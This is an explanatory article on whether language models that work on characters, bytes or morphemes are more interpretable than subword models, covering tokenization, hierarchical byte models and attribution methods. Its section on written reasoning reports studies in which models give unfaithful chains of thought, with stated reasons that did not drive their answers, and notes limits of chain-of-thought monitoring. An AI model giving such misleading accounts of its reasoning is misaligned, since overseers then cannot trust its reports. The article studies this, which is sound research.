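# Are AI systems that work on characters or morphemes more interpretable than systems that work on subword tokens?

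## Characters, bytes, morphemes and subword tokens

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Given the start of a sentence, the network computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers decide what counts as a piece before training. In nearly every large model of 2026, it is a subword token, a fragment of text ranging from one character to a whole word. These tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, chosen mostly by how often fragments occur in text. A smaller number of models work on characters or on bytes, the numbers computers use to store text. Some tokenizers are instead designed to split text into morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning or grammatical function.

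Interpretability research tries to explain how a network arrives at its outputs. The choice of unit matters to this work because people can read the units directly, unlike anything else inside the network. Subword tokens often look arbitrary. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) lists a "lack of meaning and interpretability" among the known drawbacks of tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens.

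### One word, three segmentations

The English word "unhappiness" has eleven characters: u, n, h, a, p, p, i, n, e, s, s. It has three morphemes: the prefix *un-* ("not"), the adjective *happy*, and the suffix *-ness*, which turns an adjective into the name of a state. Spelling already complicates this division, because the *y* of *happy* appears as *i* before the suffix. A program that only cuts the written word gets *un*, *happi* and *ness*, and needs a further rule to connect *happi* with *happy*. (For many other words linguists dispute where the morphemes begin and end.)

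A subword tokenizer might split *unhappiness* into *un* and *happiness* if *happiness* was common enough in the text used to build the vocabulary to get its own entry. With different text, the same procedure might produce *unh* and *appiness*, or *un*, *happ* and *iness*. Splitting a word into characters, morphemes or subword tokens gives different results because characters are defined by the writing system, morphemes by meaning and grammar, and tokens by how often a string occurs.

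### Byte-pair encoding

Most subword vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a method of data compression. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to split words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure first splits every word into characters. It then counts each pair of neighbouring symbols across the corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and counts again. Pairs never cross a word boundary. The engineer chooses the number of merges, and the vocabulary holds the original characters plus one new symbol per merge.

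An example corpus contains five words: *unless* (6 occurrences), *under* (5), *sadness* (4), *happiness* (3) and *yes* (2). The example omits the end-of-word symbol that the 2015 method adds. At the start, the pair *e + s* is the most common, with 15 occurrences, followed by *s + s* with 13 and *u + n* with 11.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Corpus after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 15 | u n l es s · u n d e r · s a d n es s · h a p p i n es s · y es |
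| 2 | es + s | 13 | u n l ess · u n d e r · s a d n ess · h a p p i n ess · y es |
| 3 | u + n | 11 | un l ess · un d e r · s a d n ess · h a p p i n ess · y es |

The vocabulary now consists of twelve letters and three merged strings. To encode a new word, the tokenizer splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It encodes "unhappiness", which is not in the corpus, as *un, h, a, p, p, i, n, ess*. The token *un* matches the prefix, but it entered the vocabulary through *unless* and *under*, where it does not mean "not". The token *ess* is only part of the suffix *-ness*. A fourth merge would join *n* and *ess* into the full suffix, but only because that pair is now the most frequent, with 7 occurrences.

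Real tokenizers run the same loop tens of thousands of times. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 300,000 tokens. Unigram, an alternative to BPE, works from the top down with a simple statistical model of the tokens. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) notes that Unigram's tokens match morphemes better than BPE's, but describes BPE as the de facto standard, partly because its software is fast and mature.

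How a subword tokenizer splits text depends heavily on the text it was trained on. In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025) trained a BPE tokenizer with 64,000 entries on English web pages. Its tokens averaged 4.12 bytes on that text, close to whole words. On German text the average fell to 2.66 bytes, although German words are longer, so the tokenizer split them into small fragments.

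### Characters and bytes

A byte is a number from 0 to 255. Under UTF-8, the standard encoding of text on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and most other characters take two, three or four.

| Word | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| cat (English) | c, a, t | 99, 97, 116 |
| göz (Turkish, "eye") | g, ö, z | 103, 195, 182, 122 |
| 水 (Chinese, "water") | 水 | 230, 176, 180 |

Each byte in *cat* is a letter, and many researchers, including Neitemeier and colleagues, use "character" and "byte" interchangeably for English text. In the Turkish word, however, the letter *ö* takes two bytes, 195 and 182, and neither represents anything alone. No single byte in the Chinese word is readable. For example, 230 is the first byte of 4,096 different characters.

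Subword tokenizers now mostly start from bytes too. *Training Multilingual Pre-trained Language Model with Byte-level Subwords* (2021) describes the method, which converts text into bytes and then runs BPE on the byte sequence. The 256 starting symbols can spell any string in any script, but a token can end in the middle of a character, and such a token has no readable form. Models that work directly on bytes are often called "tokenizer-free". Minixhofer and colleagues object that UTF-8 is itself the tokenizer in these models, with a vocabulary of 256.

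### One text, many token sequences

A BPE tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, which researchers call the canonical tokenization. But other sequences of tokens from the vocabulary can usually spell the same text. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to split "unhappiness", and each is a possible tokenization if all its pieces are in the vocabulary. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

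Canonical sequences can look odd. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives examples from the tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The string "Thing" could be split as *Th + ing*, which an English reader might find natural, but the canonical form is *T + hing*. The order of the merges determines the split, and BPE does not search for the longest or most sensible pieces.

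A trained model also assigns some probability to non-canonical token sequences. Strictly, the probability of a text is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it, but ordinary software counts only one. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* gives algorithms that approximate the full sum. It also describes a practical symptom of the problem, in which one extra space at the end of a prompt can drastically change a model's output because it changes the tokens.

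Token boundaries also depend on later letters. Minixhofer and colleagues give the example of "Hello Wor!" and "Hello World!". A typical tokenizer puts a boundary after the *r* in "Wor!" but would normally keep "World" whole, so a boundary after *r* already carries information about the next letter. A given string has only one byte sequence, and later text never changes it.

### From token to prediction

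Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that passes each unit through a stack of similar layers. One example is Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026), by the German laboratory Aleph Alpha Research, gives its dimensions. Suppose the text so far ends in the token *un*.

The tokenizer replaces *un* with an integer, its position in a vocabulary of 128,256 entries. That integer selects one row of a table. The row is a list of 4,096 numbers called the token's embedding. The model does not receive the letters *u* and *n*. Even two tokens that share most of their letters have separate rows, and any relation between those rows comes from training.

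The vector then passes through 32 layers, each with two main steps. The attention step compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at its own and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current vector. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B does this in 32 parallel units called attention heads. Information moves between positions only through attention. The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result back to 4,096 numbers and adds it to the current vector. The vector at a position after any layer is called a hidden state.

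After the last layer, an output matrix converts the hidden state into 128,256 scores, one for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The token *happiness* may receive a high probability if it suits the context.

Researchers can study this process with attribution, which scores how much each input unit contributes to an output, for instance by deleting the unit and measuring how far the output's probability falls. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as grammatical number, from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

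They need an intervention for that, which means changing hidden states or attention during a run to test whether these cause the output. For example, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states of neighbouring bytes throughout 7 of a model's 28 layers in *Byte Language Models* and found its performance on several tasks nearly intact.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, which converts it into scores over the model's vocabulary. These scores rank words and word fragments in a subword model, but only bytes in a byte model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to represent a hidden state as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

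### Models that work on characters or bytes

The simplest alternative to subword tokens is to feed bytes to an unchanged transformer. The embedding table shrinks to 256 rows, but the sequence becomes about four times as long, and the network must run all its layers at every position.

Gigant and colleagues tested what such a flat model loses by training byte models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and adding the effects of tokenization one at a time. In one run they summed the embeddings of every four bytes for the first 50,000 training steps, so the model processed four times as much text with the same compute. This produced a large gain that persisted after they returned to single bytes. Marking where subwords begin or end also lowered the loss, although the benefit of marking ends disappeared when the marks were removed. A bigger embedding table and a loss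 computed per subword made little difference. At this scale, byte models are at a disadvantage mainly because they process text more slowly and lack subword boundaries.

Wang and colleagues compared flat byte models with subword models by bits per byte, which is the total prediction loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. The byte models predicted better at equal parameter counts, but the subword models predicted better at equal training compute. The byte models also had a special training schedule and extra embeddings for short byte strings, which the subword models lacked, so their advantage at equal size does not come from using bytes alone. The main set of models ranged from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. Training has reached 1.5 trillion bytes of text with *EvaByte*, an openly released byte model.

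Hierarchical models avoid most of the extra computation. A small encoder processes the bytes and pools each group of them into a single vector, a large transformer works on the pooled vectors, and a small decoder turns its outputs back into bytes. The designs differ in how they group the bytes. The crudest rule starts a new group after a fixed number of bytes, and *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares a model that uses this kind of rule with a matching BPE model, both with 350 million parameters. The rule is easy to implement, but it can split the same word differently each time the word occurs.

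Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, draw the boundaries by uncertainty. A separate small byte model computes the entropy of the next byte,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the 256 possible bytes v. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible, and one of the paper's rules starts a new group, called a patch, wherever it exceeds a threshold. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?" the opening letter of the answer is hard to predict, but once *M* stands there the rest of *Mozart* is easy. Unlike tokens, patches belong to no fixed list. Pagnoni and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes and report parity with Llama 3 at equal training compute.

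Hwang and colleagues do without the separate model. Their H-Net learns its boundaries together with everything else. At each position it compares a projection q of the current vector with a projection k of the preceding one, computes

p = ½ (1 − cos(q, k)),

and places a boundary where p reaches 0.5, that is, where neighbouring vectors point in sufficiently different directions. The resulting chunks average 4.5 to 5 bytes, close to the length of BPE tokens. One should not read too much into that agreement, since a term in the training loss pushes the network towards a target rate of compression. H-Net has matched a BPE transformer at sizes above one billion parameters, and its main network can itself be another H-Net, which groups chunks into larger chunks.

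A third rule groups characters by word. Neitemeier and colleagues split text at whitespace, pool each word's characters into one vector and have the main transformer process these word vectors, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* extends this design to 70 billion. Aleph Alpha trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on nearly 4 trillion words and converted Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, keeping their layers and replacing the vocabulary. In the 8-billion-parameter model, an encoder of 119 million parameters replaced an embedding table of 525 million. The weights and 200 pre-training checkpoints are public, so outside researchers can study them.

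Byte models now take much less training to obtain, because existing subword models can be converted into them. Minixhofer and colleagues converted two open subword models from the Allen Institute for AI into byte models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, using less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget. The converted models still use subwords, because they add to each byte's embedding the old embedding of the longest subword that ends at that byte.

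Adoption has lagged behind the research. In December 2025 Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that every leading language model still relied on subword tokens. In May 2026, in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*, Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues still described the use of byte models as limited, which they attributed to slow generation. Even a hierarchical model writes one byte at a time, and each step requires loading the decoder's weights from memory again. Their faster variants, tested at 1 and 3 billion parameters, draft several bytes at once. By their estimate, one variant cuts memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss in task performance, and a more aggressive one cuts it by up to 92% with some loss. Aleph Alpha adapted vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, to serve its word-pooled models to many users at once.

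### Morphological segmenters

Work on morphemes mostly changes the tokenizer and leaves the transformer as it is. The model still looks up each unit in a table, but the units follow the structure of words. Researchers are most interested in agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Finnish, which build long words by adding suffixes. In Turkish, for example, *göz* ("eye") becomes *gözlük* ("glasses") and then *gözlükçü* ("optician").

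Tools for splitting words into morphemes have mostly been developed language by language, according to *VerChol* (2026). Morfessor, from 2007, segments Finnish without labelled examples by looking for the set of pieces that describes the corpus most compactly. TurkishTokenizer uses morphological analysis with BPE as a fallback, and reverses sound changes that obscure a stem. MorphBPE, which covers several languages, keeps BPE's merge procedure but constrains it with morpheme boundaries. *VerChol* proposes a common pipeline with interchangeable linguistic modules.

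Many morpheme-based tokenizers cannot reproduce the exact text they encoded, which is a serious defect in a model that has to generate text. *Morpheus* (2026) presents a morpheme-based Turkish tokenizer that is exactly reversible. Compared with byte-level BPE, its sequences are 30% longer, generation is 1.8 times slower, and prediction loss per character is 2.8% higher. It also handles stems that change form less well. These measurements come from a small language-modelling test, and *Morpheus* leaves building a full Turkish language model with the tokenizer to later work.

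## What the claim says, and four meanings of "interpretable"

Models that work on characters or morphemes usually pay for it with longer sequences and slower generation. Researchers often name interpretability as one of the benefits, but mostly in a single remark. The full argument behind the remark has three premises:

1. Characters or morphemes mean something to a reader, and subword tokens often do not.
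2. The model's internal computation keeps to its input units.
3. People can trace a computation over such units more fully, or with less effort.

The conclusion is that a model working on characters or morphemes is more interpretable than a model working on subword tokens.

*Morpheus* gives a strong version of premise 1, describing even the tokenizers that reproduce text exactly as "blind to the morphemes that carry meaning". The premise is plausible for morphemes but weaker for characters. Readers of English recognise the letter *h*, but it has no meaning of its own, whereas *happiness* has a meaning and can be a single subword token. Readers would not even recognise many of the bytes in Turkish or Chinese text.

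The argument depends mostly on premise 2. A tokenizer determines only what enters the network, and attention can start combining neighbouring positions in the first layer. Suppose a character model has merged the eleven letters of "unhappiness" into one vector by its fifth layer. A researcher studying the twentieth layer would then have to interpret word vectors, and the readable letters at the input would be of little help. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) examines whether existing language models that receive text one character at a time reason over characters throughout or "internally reconstruct higher-level lexical units". An intervention in the paper links this reconstruction to accurate predictions. But those models had learned from subword tokens, so a model trained on characters from the start could behave differently.

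Premise 3 must account for sequence length. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. If "unhappiness" is split into *un* and *happiness*, each head computes three attention weights within the word, for a total of 3,072. If the word is split into eleven letters, each head computes 66, for a total of 67,584. Each letter is simple, but there are 22 times as many connections to follow. Hierarchical models have fewer connections, but nobody can read their pooled vectors directly.

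### Who makes the claim, and on what evidence

*Charformer* (Tay, Tran and colleagues, 2021) presents a byte-level transformer from Google that learns to group bytes into blocks. It calls these learned subwords "directly interpretable" in one place and interpretable only "to some extent" in another. The evidence is a single figure showing the scores that the model gave to blocks of different sizes in the phrase "on subword tokenization". The figure covers only the module that forms the blocks, not the 30 transformer layers that follow.

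Altinok (2026), in *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale*, concludes that tokenizing Turkish by morphemes yields "transparent, linguistically grounded behavior". Altinok's evidence is four example attribution heatmaps from recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

The most careful version of the claim concerns only the tokenizer. *Morphology-Aware Reversible Semantic Tokenization and Hierarchical Word Composition for Tamil Language Models* (Murugan, 2026) describes a system that converts மரங்களை ("trees", as the object of a verb) into the dictionary form மரம் ("tree") and separate labels for noun, plural and accusative case. Tamil stems often change before an ending, and one example in the paper lists five nouns that change in five different ways before the accusative. The system gives all five the same accusative label, which a program that only splits the written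 word could not do.

These tokens are readable in a strong sense, but they can still mislead. The form மரத்தால் can be read as "by the tree" or as a conditional form of a verb, depending on the sentence. The tokenizer uses its default reading regardless of the sentence, so a clear label can be wrong. Readability also depends on how many words the analyser recognises. On the opening line of the *Thirukkural*, a classical Tamil work, an early release recognised four of the seven words and produced 95 tokens, of which 75 were bytes. After repairs, it recognised all seven words and produced 41 tokens, compared with nine from a compact BPE tokenizer.

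Murugan tested the tokenizer by regenerating 574,379 word forms, without a failure, and then compared Tamil-to-English translation across models with 19 million parameters. The model using morpheme tokens scored 10.63 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the best of three existing tokenizers scored 9.92. Murugan trained each system only once. These tests measure reversibility and translation quality, not how well anyone can understand the model.

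Even the gain in translation quality may not come from the linguistic units. Antall and Saha (2026), in *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, note that a morphology-aware tokenizer also cuts text more finely than BPE, so a plain comparison mixes the effects of morphology and finer cutting. When they separated the two in Amharic and Hausa, the effect of finer cutting changed sign between languages and between implementations. The morpheme model in the Tamil experiment also cut text more finely, processing about 71 positions per sentence compared with about 25 for the best rival.

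One of Murugan's experiments does examine a model's internals. A compact variant summarises each word's grammatical labels in one vector, then reads the original labels again after the encoder has processed the sentence. Bypassing this second reading in trained models raised their loss by 17% to 22%. The variant therefore uses the labels, but the result does not show how it turns an accusative label into English word order. Murugan also lists the "human-readable semantic tokens" separately from the "compact model-internal composer states", which are vectors like those in any network.

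### Four meanings

These authors use "interpretable" and related words for different properties. At least four need separating.

*Readable units.* A person can recognise the pieces a model takes in and puts out. This is a property of the vocabulary, so anyone can check it before training begins. Murugan claims this kind of interpretability.

*Faithful explanations in terms of input units.* The attribution scores of the input units match what the model depends on. Deleting a unit with a high score should change the output more than deleting one with a low score. Altinok's heatmaps are explanations of this type, though four examples are too few to establish that they are faithful. Readable units make the scores more informative, since a high score on the suffix *-ness* tells a reader more than a high score on *ess*, but an easily read heatmap can still be wrong about the model.

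*Decodable hidden states.* A researcher can use a probe, the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder to work out what information a vector inside the network holds. Charformer's block scores give this kind of view into one early module. Character and byte models may be at a disadvantage, because a researcher usually learns less from a logit lens that ranks single letters or bytes than from one that ranks words and word fragments.

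*A recoverable mechanism.* A researcher can describe step by step how the network computes its output, and interventions confirm the description. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with *are*. An account of the mechanism would identify where the network represents that *keys* is plural and which attention heads carry this information to the position before the verb. It would also predict that replacing "plural" with "singular" in the relevant hidden state makes the model prefer *is*. If the prediction fails, the account is wrong or incomplete.

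People who say that a model's reasoning is easier to understand seem to mean that its mechanism can be recovered, or at least that its states can be decoded. Premise 1 supports only the claim that the units are readable. Any stronger conclusion also requires premises 2 and 3, and the published claims offer little evidence for either.

### A random network and a cipher machine

Two imaginary cases show that a model can have readable units without having an understandable computation. The first is an untrained transformer the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with random weights and a vocabulary of 26 letters and a space. It processes "unhappiness" letter by letter and assigns a probability to each possible next character. Anyone can read its input and output.

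Attribution works on this network too. Deleting the first *p* shifts the probability of some letter by a definite amount, and a report of that amount is perfectly faithful but useless, because the shift reflects no regularity in the language or in the network. Some hidden states are also decodable. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so they are almost perpendicular. A simple probe could therefore identify the letter at a given position from its embedding, and would probably still succeed some layers later. Interventions would have repeatable effects. But no description of the computation would be shorter than the list of the network's eight billion weights.

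Nobody claims that an untrained network is interpretable, and a defender of character models can reply that training on letters produces a computation organised around letters. That reply may be true, but it restates premise 2, which only experiments on trained models can support.

The other case is a simplified version of the electrical cipher machines of the Second World War. The operator types a letter, and a lamp lights up under another letter. The current passes from key to lamp through three wheels, each connecting 26 contacts on one side to 26 on the other in scrambled order. After every keystroke the wheels advance like the digits of a mileage counter, so typing the same letter twice usually lights different lamps. The wheels have 26³ = 17,576 combined positions.

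Every input and output of this machine is a letter. Attribution is exact, since changing the seventh typed letter changes only the seventh output letter. The intermediate states are also readable if someone labels the contacts between the wheels with letters. An observer could then see that *T* became *K* after one wheel, *C* after two and *W* at the lamp, but would not know why and could not predict what the next *T* would become.

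The machine becomes easy to understand once you have the wiring diagram. From three lists of 26 connections, the starting position and the rule for turning the wheels, you can predict every output, and you could test the prediction by swapping two wires. All of the understanding comes from the diagram, which would work just as well if the keys were labelled with 26 colours instead of letters. Researchers who study an open language model also have its complete wiring, in its weights. But there are billions of weights, and using readable input units does not make the wiring any shorter.

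The same point holds exactly for a transformer. Suppose an engineer renumbers the vocabulary of a trained character model with a permutation σ and reorders the embedding table E to match, so that the new table satisfies

E′[σ(i)] = E[i].

Feeding the new model the sequence σ(x₁), σ(x₂), … produces exactly the hidden states that x₁, x₂, … produced in the old one. This holds even if σ replaces each letter with a different one, so that the input is gibberish to people. Readable units therefore don't change the computation, although they make the results of attribution or the logit lens easier to report.

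Where a tokenizer cuts the text, however, changes what the network has to learn. A model has to learn the spelling of *happiness* if it receives the word as one token, but has to learn that the letters form a word if it receives all nine separately. If characters or morphemes make the inside of a model easier to understand, it must be through differences like these.

### Written reasoning

"Reasoning" can also mean the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. This text is no easier to read when a model works on characters instead of subwords. A subword model may write "Therefore the answer is 12" as six or seven tokens and a byte model as 26 bytes, but the reader sees the same sentence.

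The text is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness with 4,834 pairs of ordinary yes-or-no questions. Each pair made the same comparison in both directions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, so the correct answers were always opposite. They collected ten responses per question from each of 15 models by six developers.

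One pair of questions was whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. By the same reasoning, the answer to the second question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the paper's printed example, it argued that "south of" does not meaningfully apply to places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but together they suggest that something other than the stated reasons influenced the answers.

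Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only under strict conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards yes or towards no on that whole group of questions, and the question it did worse on had to be the one whose correct answer went against this leaning. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
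|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that rewording a question may lead a model to recall different facts and then reason honestly from them. But they used probes and found that hidden states already carried part of the bias towards yes or no before the written reasoning began, though they regard the evidence as preliminary. A low rate does not prove faithfulness either, because a model can answer both questions consistently and still give reasons that had no part in the answer.

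As far as is publicly known, all the leading models of that period used subword tokens, yet the rates in the table differ by a factor of more than 300. Most of this variation in how faithful written reasoning is must therefore come from something other than the kind of unit.

In late 2026 researchers were making growing use of chains of thought to monitor models, although, as *Position* (2026) puts it, the text is "not guaranteed to be faithful". Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual steps matter. They let small versions of the Qwen3 model solve mathematics problems, then generated 50 fresh continuations from each point in a solution and counted how many reached the original final answer. The importance of a step a, after the text s, is the difference it makes:

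A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the probability of reaching that answer before the step and Q is the probability after it. In one geometry solution, two steps both began by suggesting that there might be an error. The first, a general suggestion to check the problem setup, changed nothing. The second questioned the coordinates of one point, uncovered a wrong sign, and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

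The two steps look equally important on the page, and a person or a program can read every word of a solution without knowing which words mattered. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed.

Some researchers therefore compare the text with the model's hidden states. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to check whether a model relies on the same internal features when it answers directly as when it writes out its reasoning first. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks the content of hidden states across layers and written steps, and describes it with representative tokens from the model's vocabulary.

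## Explaining a decision by its input units

A written chain of thought may leave out what determined an answer. Attribution instead scores the input directly. It gives each unit one score, so the explanation can't be more detailed than the units.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Let f be the output to be explained, for example the sentiment score a classifier gives a review. Two common methods, both used in *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), compare the real input with a baseline that carries no information, such as a text made only of "unknown" tokens.

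Integrated gradients moves the embeddings in a straight line from the baseline x̄ to the real input x and adds up the effect of each unit along the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The derivative measures how sensitive the output is to unit i at one point on the line. An embedding contains many numbers, so the dot product reduces them to one score per unit. Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps (Zafar and colleagues used 300). The method requires access to the network's weights.

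Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the units are the players, and v(S) is the output when only the units in the set S are present. With n units, the score of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In other words, add the units one at a time in random order, note how much the output changes when unit i arrives, and average over all orders. This requires only the model's outputs, but it requires them for all 2ⁿ subsets. With 30 units there are already more than a billion. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, estimates the scores from a sample of subsets, so two runs on the same text can disagree.

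Under both methods, the scores add up to the difference between the real output and the baseline output. Leave-one-out, which deletes each unit in turn and records the change in output, lacks this property.

### A worked example

Imagine a classifier that receives the single word "unhappiness" as *un*, *happi* and *ness*, and gives it a sentiment score of −4. Its output follows the rule

f = −2u + 4h − 6uh,

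where u is 1 if *un* is present and 0 if it is absent, and h does the same for *happi*. The suffix has no effect. *Happi* alone scores +4 and *un* alone scores −2. The last term makes the prefix reverse the stem, so the two together score −4.

The Shapley value of *un* is the average change it makes to the score when it is added before *happi* and when it is added after. Adding *un* first changes the score by −2. Adding it second takes the score from +4 to −4, a change of −8. The average is −5. *Happi* changes the score by +4 when it is added first and by −2 when it is added second, which averages +1. *Ness* gets 0, and the three values add up to −4.

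Integrated gradients gives the same result. Both u and h increase together from 0 to 1, with α as their shared value. The derivative with respect to u is −2 − 6α, which integrates to −5, and the derivative with respect to h is 4 − 6α, which integrates to +1. The two methods agree here because the rule is simple, but they usually differ on a real network. Leave-one-out would give −8 for *un* and −2 for *happi*, which add up to −10, although the word scored −4.

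Suppose a second classifier's tokenizer splits *unhappiness* into *unh* and *appiness*. This classifier also scores the whole word −4. On its own, *unh* scores 0, and *appiness* scores +2 because it resembles *happiness*. The Shapley values are −3 for *unh* and −1 for *appiness*. They describe this classifier as accurately as the earlier scores described the first. But a reader cannot find the negation in them, and *appiness* has a negative score even though it looks positive.

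A third classifier works on letters and follows the same rule as the first, except that u is 1 only if both letters of *un* are present, and h is 1 only if all five letters of *happi* are. Shapley values divide each term of the rule equally among the letters it needs. The *u* and the first *n* each get −2/2 − 6/7, or about −1.86. Each letter of *happi* gets 4/5 − 6/7, or about −0.06.

| Units | Scores | Total |
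|---|---|---|
| *un*, *happi*, *ness* | −5, +1, 0 | −4 |
| *unh*, *appiness* | −3, −1 | −4 |
| eleven letters | −1.86 for *u* and the first *n*, −0.06 for each letter of *happi*, 0 for the rest | −4 |

The letters of *happi* add up to −0.29, although *happi* as a single unit scored +1. The classifier combines the two morphemes by the same rule in both cases. The sign changed because the reversal term, −6, is now divided among seven letters, five of which are in *happi*. Letter scores are finer than morpheme scores, but they don't necessarily add up to them.

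### From pieces to words

Subword splits also cause problems in ordinary sentences. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, give the example of "My grandpa went to Himalayas and saw a", where the tokenizer splits *grandpa* into *grand* and *pa*, and *Himalayas* into *Himal* and *ayas*. They suggest either giving each word the average score of its tokens or treating those tokens as a single player when computing Shapley values. A third option is to add the tokens' scores.

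Averaging makes models with different units hard to compare. In the worked example the average is −1.33 over three morphemes and −0.36 over eleven letters, so the same word with the same effect would seem almost four times less important in the character model. Adding avoids this, because it keeps the total of −4 in every row of the table. (In a longer text only the total over the whole text is guaranteed, and the share of one word can still depend on how the tokenizer cuts it.)

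Adding up the scores of a word's pieces hides what each piece contributed, so the sum can't show whether the model uses a prefix. A score of −4 for "unhappiness" could come from a prefix that reverses a positive stem, or from a network that has memorised the whole word as negative. If two pieces of a word had scores of +5 and −5, their sum would be zero, the same as for a word the model ignored.

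Grouping the pieces before computing scores can give different results from adding up the pieces' scores afterwards. In the letter classifier, removing and restoring *un* and *happi* as blocks recovers the scores of −5 and +1. Grouping first also leaves fewer subsets to evaluate, which affects stability. Zafar and colleagues ran KernelSHAP ten times on each text and compared the units that ranked in the top quarter. When they grouped tokens into sentences first, the median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher than for tokens. When they added token scores into sentence scores afterwards, the sentence scores were often less stable than the token scores.

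### Do the scores fall on the right letters?

If a character model gives finer explanations, its letter scores should pick out the endings that carry grammatical information. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues tested this in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (2018). They used two types of network that read single Finnish, Spanish or Swedish words letter by letter and predict features such as gender and tense. One was a convolutional network, which applies small filters to stretches of up to six letters. The other was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the word in both directions. Both predicted about 89% to 95% of the features correctly.

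The attribution method, contextual decomposition, splits every value z in the network into two parts,

z = β + γ,

where β comes from a chosen set of letters and γ from everything else. It carries both parts through the network, and the β that reaches the output is the contribution of the chosen letters. The split is exact for linear steps and approximate for non-linear ones. Since the method can score several letters as a set, it can also capture what they do together.

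Godin and colleagues first checked the method on a case with a known answer. They added an artificial character to some Spanish words and trained a convolutional network to tell singular from plural. When the character marked the singular perfectly, the method always ranked it highest. When it appeared equally often in both classes, the method credited other letters instead. Few attribution studies include such a check, though here it covers only the convolutional network.

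They then compared the scores with hand-made segmentations, using 755 pairs of a word and a grammatical feature. The highest-scoring letters matched the linguists' choice at least half the time in almost every setting. The rate was 76% to 93% when a match with either of the two highest-scoring strings counted. The test was somewhat generous because it considered only strings of the same length as the correct one. When the letters did not have to be adjacent, the rate stayed above 67% for Spanish and Swedish but was just over 50% for Finnish.

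In the Spanish adjective *económicas*, the *a* contributed most to the prediction "feminine" and the *s* to "plural", which matches Spanish grammar. In the Finnish verb *olivat* ("were"), the letter *i* marks the past tense. The convolutional network relied on it, but the BiLSTM's highest score fell on the *v*, which belongs to the third person plural ending, even though the model predicted the tense correctly. Perhaps the BiLSTM had learned a cue that linguists would not use, or perhaps the decomposition attributed the prediction to the wrong letter. Comparing an explanation with a manual segmentation can show whether it is plausible, but not which of these happened.

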